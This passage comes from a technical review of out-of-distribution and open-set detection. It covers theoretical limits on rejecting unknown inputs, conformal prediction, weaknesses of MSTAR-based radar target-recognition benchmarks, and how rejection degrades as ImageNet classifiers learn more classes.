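Suppose 10% of the known vehicles are under camouflage netting, where they look like shapeless mounds. In world A, the unknown inputs are harvesters in open fields, which never look like mounds. In world B, the unknown inputs are haystacks under netting, which look exactly like the hidden vehicles. In both worlds, half of all inputs are unknown.

| Rule for mounds | Error in world A | Error in world B |
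|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 50% |
| Reject | 5% | 5% |

The best rule in world A accepts mounds, and the best rule in world B rejects them. The training data contain only known vehicles and are the same in both worlds, so no algorithm can determine from them which world it is in. If it accepts all mounds, its error in world B is 45 points above the best possible. If it rejects them all, its error in world A is 5 points above the best possible. The best compromise is to accept 10% of mounds at random, which makes its error 4.5 points above the best possible in either world. More training data wouldn't reduce this gap.

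Fang and colleagues prove that rejection isn't learnable for the collection of all possible worlds, because known and unknown inputs overlap in some of them. The result applies to any set of rules that offers more than one way to separate known from unknown. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of fixing a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

The worlds can contain the same unknowns and still require different rules. If haystacks make up only 1% of inputs in world B, accepting mounds gives an error of 1% and rejecting them gives 9.9%, so the best rule is now to accept them. An algorithm that has never seen an unknown input cannot learn how common such inputs will be.

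*GradPCA* (2025) states that for any detector and any distribution of known inputs, some distribution of unknown inputs makes the detector no better than guessing. Choosing only unknown inputs that the detector accepts produces such a distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers detectors that use a single rejection score. Many different inputs usually share the same score, so some sets of unknown inputs have exactly the same distribution of scores as the known inputs. The detector then rejects both at the same rate at any threshold.

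### When known and unknown inputs never overlap

Assuming that no input can be both known and unknown does not avoid these results. For example, a gate might have to admit genuine badge numbers and reject forged ones. No number is both, but the genuine numbers follow no pattern, and the training list contains only 1,000 of the 500,000 genuine badges. The list would be the same whether a given unlisted number was genuine or forged, so the gate cannot use it to tell which. Admitting all unlisted numbers lets in every forgery, while rejecting them all turns away 99.8% of the genuine badges.

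Fang and colleagues prove that rejection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Their result uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a set of rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. But rejection is unlearnable if the VC dimension is finite, the rules can accept infinitely many inputs, and every input is rejected by at least one rule.

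For fully connected networks, they find that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, rejection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. In the badge example, a long enough training list would contain nearly every genuine number, but only if there are finitely many.

Digital images technically meet this condition, since a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour has a finite number of possible versions, about 10^7398. But the theorem concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit, and no real training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of those pictures. The set of available rules also has to be extremely flexible. With one known class and ten possible inputs, under mild conditions it must include all 1,024 ways to divide the inputs into known and unknown, except the one that rejects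 everything.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows in another way why VC dimension fails here. It treats the problem as learning from positive examples alone and quotes a 1984 remark by Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory. Valiant thought it reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but preferred not to discuss the distribution for non-elephants.

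If an algorithm has only its examples and a set of rules that includes the right one, it can safely accept an input only if every rule in the set that fits the examples would accept it. Suppose the right rule is an upright rectangle in the plane. The safe region is then the smallest rectangle around the examples, and with enough examples it includes nearly all the known inputs. If the right rule is a flat boundary, the safe region is a polygon around the examples, which may need more and more corners. Ben-David and colleagues restate a classical theorem by which rejection is learnable for rectangles but not for flat boundaries, even though rectangles have the higher VC dimension (4 versus 3). A linear classifier therefore has a problem even before we measure its open space, because examples from one side of a flat boundary don't determine where the boundary lies.

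### Assumptions that make rejection learnable

The most encouraging case is far unknowns, which are separated from known inputs by a gap. Suppose every forged badge number differs from every genuine one by at least 100. The 99 numbers on either side of each genuine number then can't be forged, so a training list of 1,000 genuine numbers can rule out forgery for nearly 200,000. Fang and colleagues prove that rejection is learnable when there is such a gap and the space of possible inputs is bounded. A nearest-neighbour detector is enough, provided the known classes are learnable. They say it is an open question whether detection is feasible for near unknowns, which may overlap with known inputs.

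They also consider the case where the known inputs could have only finitely many distributions, as when developers work with a few fixed datasets. Rejection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error both on the known inputs and on every kind of unknown input that might accompany them. The example of the netted vehicles fails this condition because no rule can accept all the known mounds and reject all the unknown ones.

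Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish two kinds of guarantee in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Under *uniform* learnability, an engineer can calculate in advance how many training examples will achieve a given error in every world. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm still reaches that error and stops, but the number of examples it needs depends on the world, and the engineer cannot know an upper limit in advance.

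| Assumption | Uniformly learnable | Non-uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size between known and unknown inputs | If the known inputs fit in a region of known size | Yes |
| No overlap, and the density of known or unknown inputs changes gradually | If the known inputs fit in a region of known size | Yes |
| No overlap, and the known inputs occupy a convex region | No | No |
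| The same, with no concentration of known inputs on its edge | No | Yes |

The assumption about gradual change offers a way to handle near unknowns. If the density of known inputs falls smoothly to zero before the unknown region begins, few known inputs can lie close to the border. An algorithm can then reject everything in the sparse areas while rejecting few known inputs.

Even if the known inputs lie in a convex region, one without dents or holes, an algorithm may not be able to accept most of them safely. Suppose 99% of them lie exactly on the edge of a disc. The algorithm can safely accept only inputs within the polygon that joins its training examples. Nearly all later known inputs will fall on the arcs just outside that polygon, so the algorithm will reject almost all of them, however many examples it has.

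Without further assumptions, the absence of overlap between known and unknown inputs gives almost no benefit. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if 10% of inputs are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 9% in every case without overlap. Accepting every input gives an error of 10%. Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever some available rule makes no errors.

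A wider domain also makes the favourable assumptions harder to satisfy. More varied conditions enlarge the region that known inputs occupy, and nearer unknowns shrink the gap between that region and the unknown inputs. If a detector covers the known region with balls as wide as the gap allows, halving the gap about doubles the number of balls needed along each dimension. With ten features, the detector needs up to about 1,000 times as many balls, and each needs a training example.

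### Whether worst cases describe practical domains

Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, despite the pessimistic theorems. They suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties, and that methods may be handling average samples rather than the worst ones. This is a fair reply, because the theorems are about detectors that must succeed in every world of a collection, whereas an engineer needs a detector to succeed only in the worlds that will occur. A camera on a factory line that sees only bottles and the occasional foreign object doesn't need to handle haystacks that look like tanks.

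However, the reply also depends on the domain. A good benchmark result suggests that the benchmark's unknowns can be separated from its known classes, but the next set of unknowns may not be separable. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector should be expected to work universally, and recommend designing different algorithms for different scenarios. That advice is harder to follow for a general-use system than on a test range, because the system's developers don't know which scenario it will encounter.

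### What conformal prediction guarantees

There is one guarantee that an engineer can get without knowing anything about the unknowns. *Conformal prediction* compares each new input with a calibration set, a collection of known inputs that played no part in training. For a rejection score that is higher for familiar inputs,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than the new one) ÷ (1 + number of calibration inputs)

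The system rejects the input if its p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 10%. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. At the 10% level, the system therefore rejects at most 10% of known inputs on average, even if the score is poor. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input wouldn't change their joint probability.

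The 20 known vehicles from the earlier threshold example can serve as a calibration set. Only one of them scores below 60, so a new picture that scores 50 has a p-value of 2 ÷ 21, just under 10%, and the system rejects it. A picture that scores 65 has a p-value of 3 ÷ 21, about 14%, and the system accepts it. As with the threshold of 60, the system accepts two of the original five unknown objects and all five near unknowns. The guarantee for known vehicles is the same for both sets of unknowns because its calculation never involves an unknown input, so it doesn't limit how many unknown inputs the system accepts.

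Conformal methods can also produce a list of candidate labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how new classes undermine this guarantee, since a list of previously seen labels can't contain a new one. In the paper's example, the next label after 100 observations has a 50% chance of being new, so the standard method's list contains the right label at most 50% of the time, although the target is 90%.

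They repair it by testing whether the label is new and, if necessary, adding a "joker" to the list to represent all unseen labels. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species. If 50 of the 1,000 animals in a sample are each the only one of their species, the estimate is about 5%. The repair requires old and new classes to come from the same population, so it would suit a survey of one forest, but not the detection of a decoy that an opponent builds after the engineer has collected the calibration data.

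The guarantee for known inputs also fails if conditions change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data to reject 10% of known inputs. Across 96 combinations of data and model, the detectors rejected 19.4% of the known inputs in the test data.

Recalibrating on the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use can solve only part of the problem, as another argument from two worlds shows. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, and 145 of them have scores that only the strangest 10% of known inputs used to have. In one world, all 1,000 inputs are known and conditions have changed. In the other, 950 are known, of which 95 have strange scores, and the other 50 strange inputs are unknown. The unlabelled data look the same in both worlds, so the system must use the same rule in both. To reject no more than 10% of known inputs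 in the first world, it can reject only 100 inputs. It can therefore reject at most 100 of the 145 strange inputs, so in the second world it catches only about 69% of the unknown ones.

Some detectors store inputs they classify as unknown and use them as examples for later decisions. Errors in this memory cause more errors. In Balachandran's model, if a share ρ of the stored examples is wrong, the next one is wrong with probability a + bρ. When b is below 1, the share settles at a ÷ (1 − b), which is 90% when a is 0.045 and b is 0.95. The measured value of b was about 0.95, and when unknown inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, known inputs came to make up over 90% of the memory. Checking each candidate against a fixed set of known examples prevents this buildup, but it doesn't make the detector better at ranking inputs.

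### How a more open domain changes what acceptance means

A detector becomes less trustworthy as unknown inputs become more common, even if its error rates never change. Suppose it receives 10,000 inputs and accepts 95% of the known ones and 30% of the unknown ones.

| Unknown share of all inputs | Known inputs accepted | Unknown inputs accepted | Unknown share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
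| 1% | 9,405 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,500 | 24% |
| 90% | 950 | 2,700 | 74% |

The detector is the same in every row, and only the share of unknown inputs increases. About one in 300 accepted inputs belongs to no known class in the top row, compared with nearly three-quarters in the bottom row. FPR95 is 30% in every row. AUROC doesn't change either because, as Fang and colleagues note, it doesn't depend on the share of unknown inputs.

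The rejections change in the opposite direction. When 1% of inputs are unknown, the detector rejects 495 known inputs and 70 unknown ones, so about seven out of eight rejections are wrong. When 90% are unknown, it rejects 50 known inputs and 6,300 unknown ones. Almost every rejection is then correct, but a human reviewer has eleven times as many to check.

When 90% of all inputs are unknown, the detector would have to accept only about 0.1% of unknown inputs, instead of 30%, to keep them at 1% of the inputs it accepts, while still accepting 95% of known inputs.

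## Laboratory tests of military target recognition

No detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input, so test results depend on which unfamiliar inputs the experimenter picks. Researchers in military target recognition have mostly picked them from one collection of radar images made in the 1990s.

### The radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as detailed as one from a much longer antenna. The radar works at night and through cloud, but its images are hard to read. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots where its corners and plates reflect the pulses back. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that even a small change in viewing angle can change which spots are brightest.

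The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the late 1990s. It contains images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, seen from nearly every side. Each of these images has a single vehicle in the middle. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) also lists 100 much larger clutter images, from which researchers can cut patches that contain no target.

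Under MSTAR's *standard operating conditions*, engineers train on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15°. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. The images show three different BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and three different T-72 tanks, but only one vehicle of each of the other eight types.

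Tests under *extended operating conditions* differ more from the training data than the standard test does. The radar may look down at 30° or 45°, the test may use other vehicles of the same type, or the experimenter may add noise, blur the image or hide part of the target. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) found more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the extended one, so many published scores cannot be compared.

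A second dataset, SAMPLE, pairs 1,345 real radar images with simulated ones. It also has ten types of vehicle, five of which are in MSTAR. The real and simulated images match unusually closely. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), the simulations use computer models of the actual vehicles that the radar measured, and SAMPLE's creators shifted the real images so that each target is in exactly the same position as in the simulation. An army with only a rough model of a foreign vehicle could not produce such a close match, so tests on SAMPLE probably understate how much simulated training data differ from reality.

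### Holding vehicles back as confusers

In a confuser-rejection test, an experimenter trains a recognizer on some types of vehicle (the targets) and keeps other types (the confusers) out of training. The recognizer then scores images of both. The experimenter sets the score threshold to accept a chosen share of the targets and counts how many confusers also pass. A separate test uses patches of clutter instead of confusers.

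Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017) ran such a test in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*. Their three targets were the BMP-2, the T-72 and the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, with 196 test images of each. The confusers were the 2S1 howitzer and the ZIL-131 truck, with 274 images of each. When an ordinary network with a threshold on its softmax probabilities accepted 90% of the targets, it also accepted 56.1% of the confusers, or about 307 of the 548 images.

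They then added a term to the training loss that pulls together the logits of images of the same type and pushes apart those of different types. This cut the false alarm rate to 20.5%, or about 112 images. A term that only pulled each type towards its own centre gave 39.9%. Neither term needs images of confusers, so separating the known classes better can improve rejection without examples of what to reject. When the same network had to sort ten known types, the better loss gave 98.2% accuracy, so high accuracy on known vehicles doesn't guarantee that a network will reject unknown ones.

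The 548 images also show only two types of confuser, the 2S1 and the ZIL-131, so they are good evidence of how this network treats those types but weak evidence of how it would treat a third. *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013) describes an early test that used the same three targets but had the 2S1 and the D7 bulldozer as confusers. A bulldozer may be easier or harder to reject than a truck, so we can't compare the two tests' false-alarm rates directly.

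Tests also differ in whether developers see any of the unknowns beforehand. In *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2005) built filters that respond strongly to one type of vehicle, and chose them using a validation set of confuser and clutter images. Their test in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (2007) was stricter, because neither the training set nor the validation set contained confuser or clutter images. They also increased the number of known classes from three to ten and reported that their filters generalized well to the larger problem.

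Srinivas likewise trained a system on ten types, then tested it separately on confusers and clutter. The system compares each type with all the others and rejects the image if no type scores above a threshold. By combining several sets of image features, it rejected both confusers and clutter better than four earlier methods did.

### The same type of vehicle with a different serial number

A recognizer also has to keep accepting targets when they look slightly different. Tanks of the same type may carry different equipment, which changes their radar echoes. Srinivas tested this by training recognizers on four types of vehicle and evaluating them on five individual T-72s. The table gives the average accuracy of the new method and of a correlation filter, the earlier method that scored lowest on these tests.

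| Test | Known types | Correlation filter | Srinivas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 10 | 88% | 95% |
| Individual T-72s | 4 | 77% | 85% |
| Radar looking down at 30° | 4 | 68% | 80% |

Both methods did worse in the extended tests, even though there were fewer types to distinguish. The new method's accuracy ranged from 79% to 89% depending on which T-72 it was classifying.

Wang and colleagues split their ten-class test by serial number. One earlier network they retested was 90.5% accurate on the individual vehicles it had trained on and 84.1% accurate on new ones. With their best loss function, the accuracies were 98.5% and 97.2%. The new vehicles are all BMP-2s and T-72s, while the familiar ones include all ten types, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from some types being easier to recognize than others.

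These results matter for rejection because an unfamiliar T-72 will probably score lower than a familiar one. Raising the threshold to keep out more trucks may therefore make the recognizer reject real tanks. The test with three targets and two confusers seems to leave this problem out, since 196 images is the number MSTAR has for a single vehicle of each target type.

### A recognizer for one transport aircraft

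In a 2017 Sandia study, Bapst and colleagues built a recognizer for the C-130 Hercules, a transport aircraft with four propeller engines. They chose two lookalikes with the same engine layout, the P-3 Orion and the Ilyushin Il-38, and took their test images from Google Earth.

| Class | Original pictures |
|---|---|
| C-130 (target) | 221 |
| P-3 | 166 |
| Il-38 | 15 |
| Other aircraft | 737 |
| Background without aircraft | 10 |

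They assumed they had no photographs of the target for training, so they rendered a purchased computer model of the C-130 once, from directly above, and made 2,000 copies with random shifts, rotations, changes of size, blurring and noise. For comparison, they also trained on a fifth of the real C-130 pictures and tested on the rest.

When the researchers built their statistical template from real pictures, new C-130 pictures had the scores it predicted, and the other aircraft and the background scored further away, so an engineer could set the threshold from the template alone. When they built it from synthetic pictures, real C-130s were still closer to the template than anything else was, but their scores were so far from the predicted ones that a threshold based on the template would have rejected most of them. To set a usable threshold, the researchers needed real pictures of the target,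 but the premise of the exercise was that they would have none.

They repeated the experiment with the P-3 as the target. The template could not distinguish it from the Il-38, and the researchers note that people also find the two hard to tell apart. A one-class support vector machine trained on synthetic P-3s did even worse and would have accepted C-130s as often as P-3s. All the methods they tried generally rejected unrelated aircraft easily.

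The C-130 also had an advantage because the researchers cropped every picture to fit it, which left a gap around smaller aircraft and cut off the wingtips of larger ones. They assumed that an earlier stage would locate each aircraft and roughly determine its orientation.

The small number of original pictures limits what the test can show. The researchers turned and shifted them to make up to 10,000 test images per class, but these copies add little information about other aircraft. If a recognizer correctly rejected all 15 Il-38s, and they were a random sample, its true acceptance rate for Il-38s could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. For the 10 background pictures, the limit would be 26%.

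### Adding a few real images to simulated ones

Flynn and colleagues asked how much a small number of real radar images could make up for this kind of mismatch. They used SAMPLE+, which adds MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE. They trained networks on simulated images of ten targets and three confusers, plus 0 to 250 real images, and tested them on the remaining real images. They compared a single network with the average of 25.

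| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets only | Accuracy with confusers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |

The 250 real images, about 19 for each type of vehicle, helped far more than the 24 extra networks. Without real images, averaging made every figure worse. Averaging can cancel out random errors but not shared ones, and the networks had presumably all learned the same peculiarities of the simulator.

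The single network in the first row separated targets from confusers moderately well but mislabeled most targets. This is possible because AUROC does not depend on whether targets are labeled correctly. In the last row, accuracy falls from 92% to 74% when confusers are included, mainly because the networks mistook many confusers for one of two target types. This happened even though the researchers chose the threshold that maximized the share of confusers correctly flagged minus the share of targets wrongly flagged. An engineer could not choose a threshold this way without examples of the confusers.

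The result is still encouraging for a user who can obtain a few real images of each target. But it depends on simulations that closely match the measured vehicles. The researchers' test set also includes confusers of the three types that the networks were trained to reject. A user with poorer simulations and entirely new confusers would probably get a lower score.

### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

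MSTAR has a flaw that affects all the scores on it. The radar usually imaged each type of vehicle on a single patch of ground, and the standard training and test images share that ground. A network may therefore learn to identify vehicles by their background, as Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. If every training picture of a tank has gravel in it and every picture of a truck has a meadow, the network may learn to call any vehicle on gravel a tank.

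Several experiments show that networks use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. Peng and colleagues describe one in which researchers removed the vehicles and their shadows from MSTAR images and trained a network on the remaining ground clutter. It identified the missing vehicle over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten types. In another experiment, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers removed the clutter, and to 27% when they covered the vehicle instead.

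Peng and colleagues measured the effect in six networks. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and calculated how much each part contributed to the network's confidence. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a part over all combinations of the other parts. Clutter contributed 24% to 44%, and in two of the networks it contributed more than the vehicle. When they cut out each vehicle with its shadow and pasted it onto real clutter from elsewhere in MSTAR, accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points.

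Some of that drop may come from the pasting, which leaves unnatural edges. But the networks also dropped 24 to 73 points when the researchers changed only the brightness of the original ground. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that one cause of the reliance on clutter is the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which follows similar patterns in the training and test images. Varying this ratio at random made networks rely less on clutter, although large networks still overfitted to it.

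To keep the networks from associating each vehicle with the ground around it, Peng and colleagues added copies of each training image with the ground blanked out or replaced by noise, and trained the networks to compute similar features for the original and the copy. The accuracy of the new networks dropped by at most 5 points on unfamiliar clutter, but their scores on the standard test were about the same as the old networks' or slightly worse. One network's standard accuracy went from 98.4% to 97.1%, while its drop on unfamiliar clutter shrank from 57 points to 1. An engineer who compared the two versions of this network only on the standard test would have chosen the one that fails on unfamiliar clutter.

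Testing at the same sites as the training data inflates scores because the ground is a reliable clue to which vehicle is present. That clue becomes useless or misleading when the vehicle moves to another site. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites early studies by Schumacher and co-workers, who found that several recognition methods owed their high scores to background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They advised against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. The 2026 paper reproduces the effect with a modern network.

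These experiments measured classification, but the ground around a vehicle could also distort a rejection test in either direction. If the held-back trucks stood on their own patch of ground, a network could reject them because of the ground, and the test would count this as recognizing an unfamiliar vehicle. The same truck parked where the T-72s stood might be accepted as a tank. To find out, an experimenter would have to swap the ground under targets and confusers and measure the false alarms again.

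### Where the example unknowns come from

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-set method built specifically for target recognition. The researchers present it as the first work on the problem, although Sandia's aircraft study had appeared five years earlier. They used DSIAC, a set of infrared images of vehicles at different distances. OpenMax and softmax thresholds worked reasonably well with targets up to 1,000 metres away, but rejection got worse as the researchers widened the range of distances. The vehicles hadn't changed, so more varied conditions alone made unfamiliar objects harder to reject.

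Their remedy adds a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main network picks the most likely type, and that type's classifier then accepts or rejects the input. According to the paper, this method outperforms many other open-set methods on both DSIAC and CIFAR-10.

A fixed threshold can also fail as the unknowns become more varied. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that thresholds for radar images become less accurate as a detector encounters more new targets, until they no longer filter out those targets effectively. The number of earlier objects doesn't affect how a fixed threshold classifies the next one, so the decline probably occurs because a larger set of unknowns includes more objects that resemble the known targets.

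Many methods need examples of unknowns during training, and it isn't obvious where to get them. In *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, Sisti and Bennette (2022) compare several ways of obtaining them for overhead and radar images. They argue that features suited to rejecting unknowns are hard to find ready-made, so a recognizer often has to learn them, and that examples from outside the training classes can help.

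One way to train a network to reject unfamiliar vehicles is to treat some known ones as unknown. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) trains on six MSTAR vehicle types and holds back the other four for the test. Each round of training picks four of the six at random to be known and treats the other two as unknown. The network thus learns rejection from changing sets of vehicles, without any images of the four test types. But images of all ten types come from the same radar and the same measurement programme, so a good score doesn't show that the network can reject a different kind of object.

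The alternatives have drawbacks too. Simulated confusers, such as those in the SAMPLE+ study, are cheap to make, but the network may learn to recognize artifacts of the simulator. Patches of clutter are real and plentiful, but a network can learn to reject trees and rocks without learning to reject a truck. Real images of other vehicles most closely resemble the likely confusers but are the most expensive to collect. Engineers would do best to hold back whole types of confuser from training, as Flynn and colleagues did with some of theirs, and report the results on those types separately.

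### How much a good score proves

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MSTAR is close to saturation, because recent methods score so highly under standard conditions that it barely distinguishes them. They also find that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes. MSTAR is still widely used, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) calls it a challenging benchmark for classifying vehicles.

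According to the review by Zhou and colleagues, MSTAR has 14,557 images of 10 types of vehicle in one radar band, while ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese dataset, has 194,324 images of 40 types in two bands. ATRNet-STAR would allow a much better test of whether systems reject unfamiliar inputs. For instance, researchers could train a system on 20 types and hold back the other 20, or train it in one band and test it in the other. They would still need to vary the ground independently of the vehicle.

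Until then, a good MSTAR result supports only the conclusion that a method can separate a few known vehicles from a few others when the same radar images them at similar angles on familiar ground. That justifies further testing, and it may be enough for a system that will only work under those conditions. It doesn't provide a reliable false-alarm rate for another site. A bad result can be more informative, because a method that accepts many confusers in this favourable setting is unlikely to do better in a harder one.

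The laboratory tests also contain a far higher proportion of targets than a real search would. About half of the images in the test by Wang and colleagues showed targets. If only 10 of 1,000 candidate objects in a radar search were targets, a recognizer that matched their best result (90% detection and 20.5% false alarms) would detect 9 targets and raise about 203 false alarms. Most of the candidates would be clutter, which may be easier to reject than a truck, but even a false-alarm rate ten times lower would leave about 20 false alarms alongside the 9 detected targets.

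## Image classifiers that must know more classes

MSTAR has only ten types of vehicle, so it can't show what happens to rejection when a system has to recognize hundreds of classes. The large tests of this use photographs from ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Researchers began with much smaller problems.

### A handful of known classes

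Six small tests became standard in open-set recognition. In the first three, a network learns six of a dataset's ten classes and must reject the other four. The table gives AUROC for two classifiers. One is an ordinary classifier with the softmax score, as reported in early studies. The other is a better-trained classifier that Vaze and colleagues tested in 2021 with the maximum logit.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Early softmax | Better training, maximum logit |
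|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 4 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 4 | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 0.677 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 0.816 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 0.805 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.577 | 0.830 |

These results looked encouraging. Five of the six scores passed 0.93, and most of the gain came from routine improvements, such as training for longer on more varied copies of the pictures, rather than from a special theory of unfamiliar inputs.

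But the tests are easy in ways that a real domain might not be. A CIFAR+10 classifier trained to recognize aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks has to reject bees and porcupines, and Vaze and colleagues point out that it may be responding to low-level differences between the pictures instead of detecting a new kind of object. Scores on TinyImageNet, which has the most known classes, were well below those on the other tests.

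Miller and colleagues found an early sign that the number of known classes matters. They trained networks on increasing numbers of TinyImageNet classes while holding openness at 18%, which means half the classes in the test were unknown. AUROC fell as the number of classes grew. But the number of unknown classes grew in proportion to the number of known ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

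### From 50 known classes to 1,000

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) varied the number of known classes while keeping the unknown pictures the same. They trained classifiers on 50 to 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 700 pictures from each class. The unknown pictures were plants from the iNaturalist collection, outdoor scenes from the SUN and Places collections, and close-ups of textures.

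With 50 known classes, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of known pictures also accepted 17.3% of unknown ones, averaged over the four collections. With 1,000 known classes, it accepted 76.9% of them. On the plants alone, the figure rose from 21.0% to 63.4%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this experiment as the first to show that detection can get much worse as known classes are added.

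The larger classifiers did worse even though they were trained on 700,000 pictures rather than 35,000. When Huang and Li held the total at 35,000, which left only 35 pictures per class for the classifier with the most classes, the false-positive rate on plants rose by 57 percentage points instead of 42.

Poorer features probably don't explain the rise. By default, Huang and Li used a network already trained on all 1,000 classes, kept its features fixed and trained only the final layer. Even a classifier for 50 classes therefore used features learned from all 1,000, which may have inflated its results.

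Their explanation is that each new class adds a region of feature space that the classifier accepts, and the boundary between known and unknown inputs has to go around all of these regions.

The threshold for accepting an image as familiar also has to drop as classes are added, because softmax splits its probability among similar classes, such as dog breeds. A lower threshold lets the classifier keep accepting familiar dogs, but it also lets in more unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that two classifiers trained on all 1,000 classes both needed a softmax threshold of only 38% to accept 95% of familiar images.

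This splitting is only part of the problem, because the energy score, which it doesn't affect, still accepted 71.0% of unknown pictures in Huang and Li's full test, compared with 77.0% for softmax.

### Sorting the classes into groups

Huang and Li's remedy is to sort the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and add a class called "others" to each group. Softmax runs separately within each group. A training picture of a terrier is labeled "terrier" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven.

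The rejection score is the lowest "others" probability across all groups, negated so that familiar pictures score higher. A picture of a terrier, which is a known class, might get its lowest "others" probability, 0.03, in the animal group, so its score is −0.03. A picture of an object outside the known classes might get at least 0.8 in every group, for a score of −0.8 or lower.

Each known picture therefore serves as an outlier for seven groups, so engineers don't have to collect outliers. This is useful because pictures outside 1,000 broad classes are hard to find. Outliers also help most when they resemble the unknowns in the test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenOOD v1.5* that outlier exposure raised AUROC on near unknowns for CIFAR-100 from 0.803 to 0.883, but they attribute this gain to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test sets.

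In Huang and Li's tests, grouping cut the average false-positive rate from 77.0% to 40.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on known classes. On the plants, going from 50 to 1,000 known classes raised the rate by only 4.8 points. The results depended heavily on the choice of groups. The average rate was 68.3% with eight random groups, and 81.4% when the sensible groups were split into 789 small ones, which is worse than no grouping.

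The recovery hasn't proved dependable. When Zhang and colleagues tested grouping on OpenOOD, a benchmark that runs about 40 methods under the same conditions, it did worse than plain softmax. Its AUROC was 0.729 on near unknowns and 0.828 on far ones, against 0.760 and 0.852 for softmax. Their grouped network was also less accurate on known classes than the ordinary one (72.8% against 76.2%), so they may not have trained it as well as its inventors did.

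### Unknown pictures that contain known objects

Some answers in these experiments were wrongly counted as errors because pictures labeled as unknown showed known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each popular set of unknowns for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

| Set of "unknown" pictures | Share with a known object |
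|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

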